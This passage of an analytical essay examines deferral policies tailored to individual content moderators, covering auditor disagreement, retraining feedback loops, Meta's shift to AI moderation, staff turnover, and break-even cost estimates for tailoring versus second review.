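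Suppose a platform bans slurs but allows people to reclaim them, and two reviewers read this exception differently. Out of 100 difficult posts, the strict reviewer removes 60. The lenient reviewer removes 30 of those 60 and leaves up everything else, so they disagree on 30 posts. The model agrees with each of them on 80 posts. The reviewers' measured accuracy depends on how the auditor reads the rule.

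| Auditor | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the exception strictly | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Reads it leniently | 70% | 100% | 80% |

With a strict auditor, a tailored policy defers to the strict reviewer and lets the model decide during the lenient reviewer's shifts. If the two reviewers work equal hours, this policy scores 90%, while a shared policy that defers everything scores 85%. A lenient auditor would score the same decisions at 75% for the tailored policy and 85% for the shared one. Tailoring therefore appears to gain 5 points or lose 10 depending on the auditor, even though the posts and reviewers are the same.

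The policy can also entrench the first auditor's reading. Only the strict reviewer now sees these posts, so all new human labels come from that person. If the platform retrains the model on them, the model will learn to remove all 30 disputed posts. Under the shared policy, the platform removed an average of 45 posts in 100. After retraining, it would remove 60 on every shift, even though nobody responsible for the rules chose the strict reading. The lenient reviewer would no longer be making decisions that could reveal the change.

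heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports that Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If those reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the models could have learned the mistake.

Methods like CLARA offer limited protection because they assume that reviewers err independently. If most reviewers misread a rule in the same way, the few who read it correctly will be marked as inaccurate. With only two reviewers, their rate of agreement alone isn't even enough to tell which is more accurate.

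A change in the rules has the same effect as a change of auditor. WYSU (2025), a US public radio station, reported in May on a new emphasis at Meta on less restrained speech. If a platform in the example switched from the strict reading to the lenient one, the strict reviewer's measured accuracy would fall from 100% to 70%, even though that person worked the same way as before. The platform could correct the old records by having auditors judge the same posts under the new rule, but it would still not know how reviewers would apply that rule. A radiologist's old readings don't have this problem, since the definition of cancer stays the same.

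A platform can test for these problems before it tailors anything by having two auditors judge the same posts independently. It can then calculate the gain from tailoring with each auditor's answers, and reject the policy if the gain disappears with either set. It should also record which version of the rules applied to each decision, and keep sending a random sample of posts to every reviewer so that disagreements stay visible.

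### Turnover and the move to AI moderation

A change of contractor can remove a whole site of moderators at once. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), the technology firm Telus laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after its contract with Meta ended. Deferral policies tailored to each of them would all have become useless at the same time. Queues organised by language could move to another site, though the new reviewers might have a different average accuracy.

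More such changes are likely. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (March 2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on outside moderation companies. Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years, but people would keep a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

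Meta has shifted content review to AI quickly. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was already doing about half of the company's content review by June. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta planned to raise this share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In November, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quoted a Guardian report of "skeleton teams" that had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

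Meta also changed the model. According to heise, the company had used Google's Gemini for moderation and told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. As in breast screening, a new model can make every tailored deferral policy out of date even if no reviewer leaves.

Tailoring can still help when the AI is more accurate than the average moderator. Meta says that its latest systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations. If the average moderator is wrong on 10% of posts, the AI would be wrong on 8.7%. If moderators' true accuracies are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, about a third of them would still outperform the AI. By the gain formula, deferring only to those moderators could raise accuracy by 0.7 points.

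The average may hide a larger difference between languages. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the AI struggles with nuance, particularly outside English. If they are right, Meta could improve its decisions by sending more posts in those languages to people who speak them. The system would need only a different threshold for each language, which would still work after any one reviewer left. Meta would also need enough speakers on duty, which is harder with smaller teams.

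### A break-even estimate for one moderator

Suppose a moderator handles 6,000 posts a month from one queue. A policy tailored to that moderator changes who decides 600 of them and improves accuracy on those by 10 points, which prevents 60 errors a month. If the policy is used with the wrong reviewer, accuracy on the same posts falls by 20 points, which adds 120 errors. Tailoring therefore reduces errors overall only if the policy is used with the wrong reviewer less than $60/(60+120)$, or 33%, of the time.

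The moderator already produces answers in the course of ordinary work, so the main cost is finding out which were right. Keswani and colleagues paid $4 for 50 judgments, or 8 cents each. At that price, having three auditors judge each of 1,000 posts would cost $240, although trained auditors would charge more.

The policy can go out of date when the moderator leaves, the platform revises the rules for this queue, or the platform replaces its AI model. Suppose the moderator stays for 18 months on average and the other two events each happen once a year. If the events happen independently, one of them occurs every 4.5 months on average. After each event, the platform takes a month to refit the policy and pays the $240 again. The table shows how far apart such events must be for tailoring to be worthwhile, assuming each does as much damage as a change of reviewer.

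| Value of an avoided error | Old policy keeps running | Immediate return to shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 43 months | 41 months |
| $1 | 7 months | 5 months |
| $2 | 5 months | 3 months |
| $10 | 3.4 months | 1.4 months |

If events are 4.5 months apart and each error costs $2, tailoring saves money only if the platform returns to the shared policy immediately. The net saving is then about $40 a month per moderator. A platform with 1,000 such moderators would save about $40,000 a month, but it would have to maintain 1,000 policies and check each for bias.

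Routine spam probably belongs near the top of the table. A mistaken removal is usually easy to reverse, and a missed advertisement does little harm. If each error costs 10 cents, the platform would need more than three years between changes to recover the cost of tailoring. It would do better to improve the shared model or let that model decide nearly all spam cases.

For credible threats of violence, if the errors added under mismatch are 20 times as harmful as those prevented, the break-even mismatch share falls from 33% to 2.4%. A one-month delay every 4.5 months gives a mismatch share of 22%, so leaving the old policy running would do far more harm than good. Returning to the shared policy immediately would require the platform to notice every change of reviewer, rule or model as soon as it happened.

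A second review is a simpler way to reduce such errors. Suppose one post in 50 in a queue is a real threat, and each reviewer independently misses 10% of threats. Of the 100 threats in 5,000 posts, one reviewer misses ten, and a second would catch nine of those. At $1 a review, adding a second review of every post costs about $560 for each extra threat caught. The second reviewer would also raise some false alarms, and two people may miss the same hard cases more often than this example assumes. But any trained reviewer who can read the language can do the job, so the platform doesn't have to refit anything when someone leaves.
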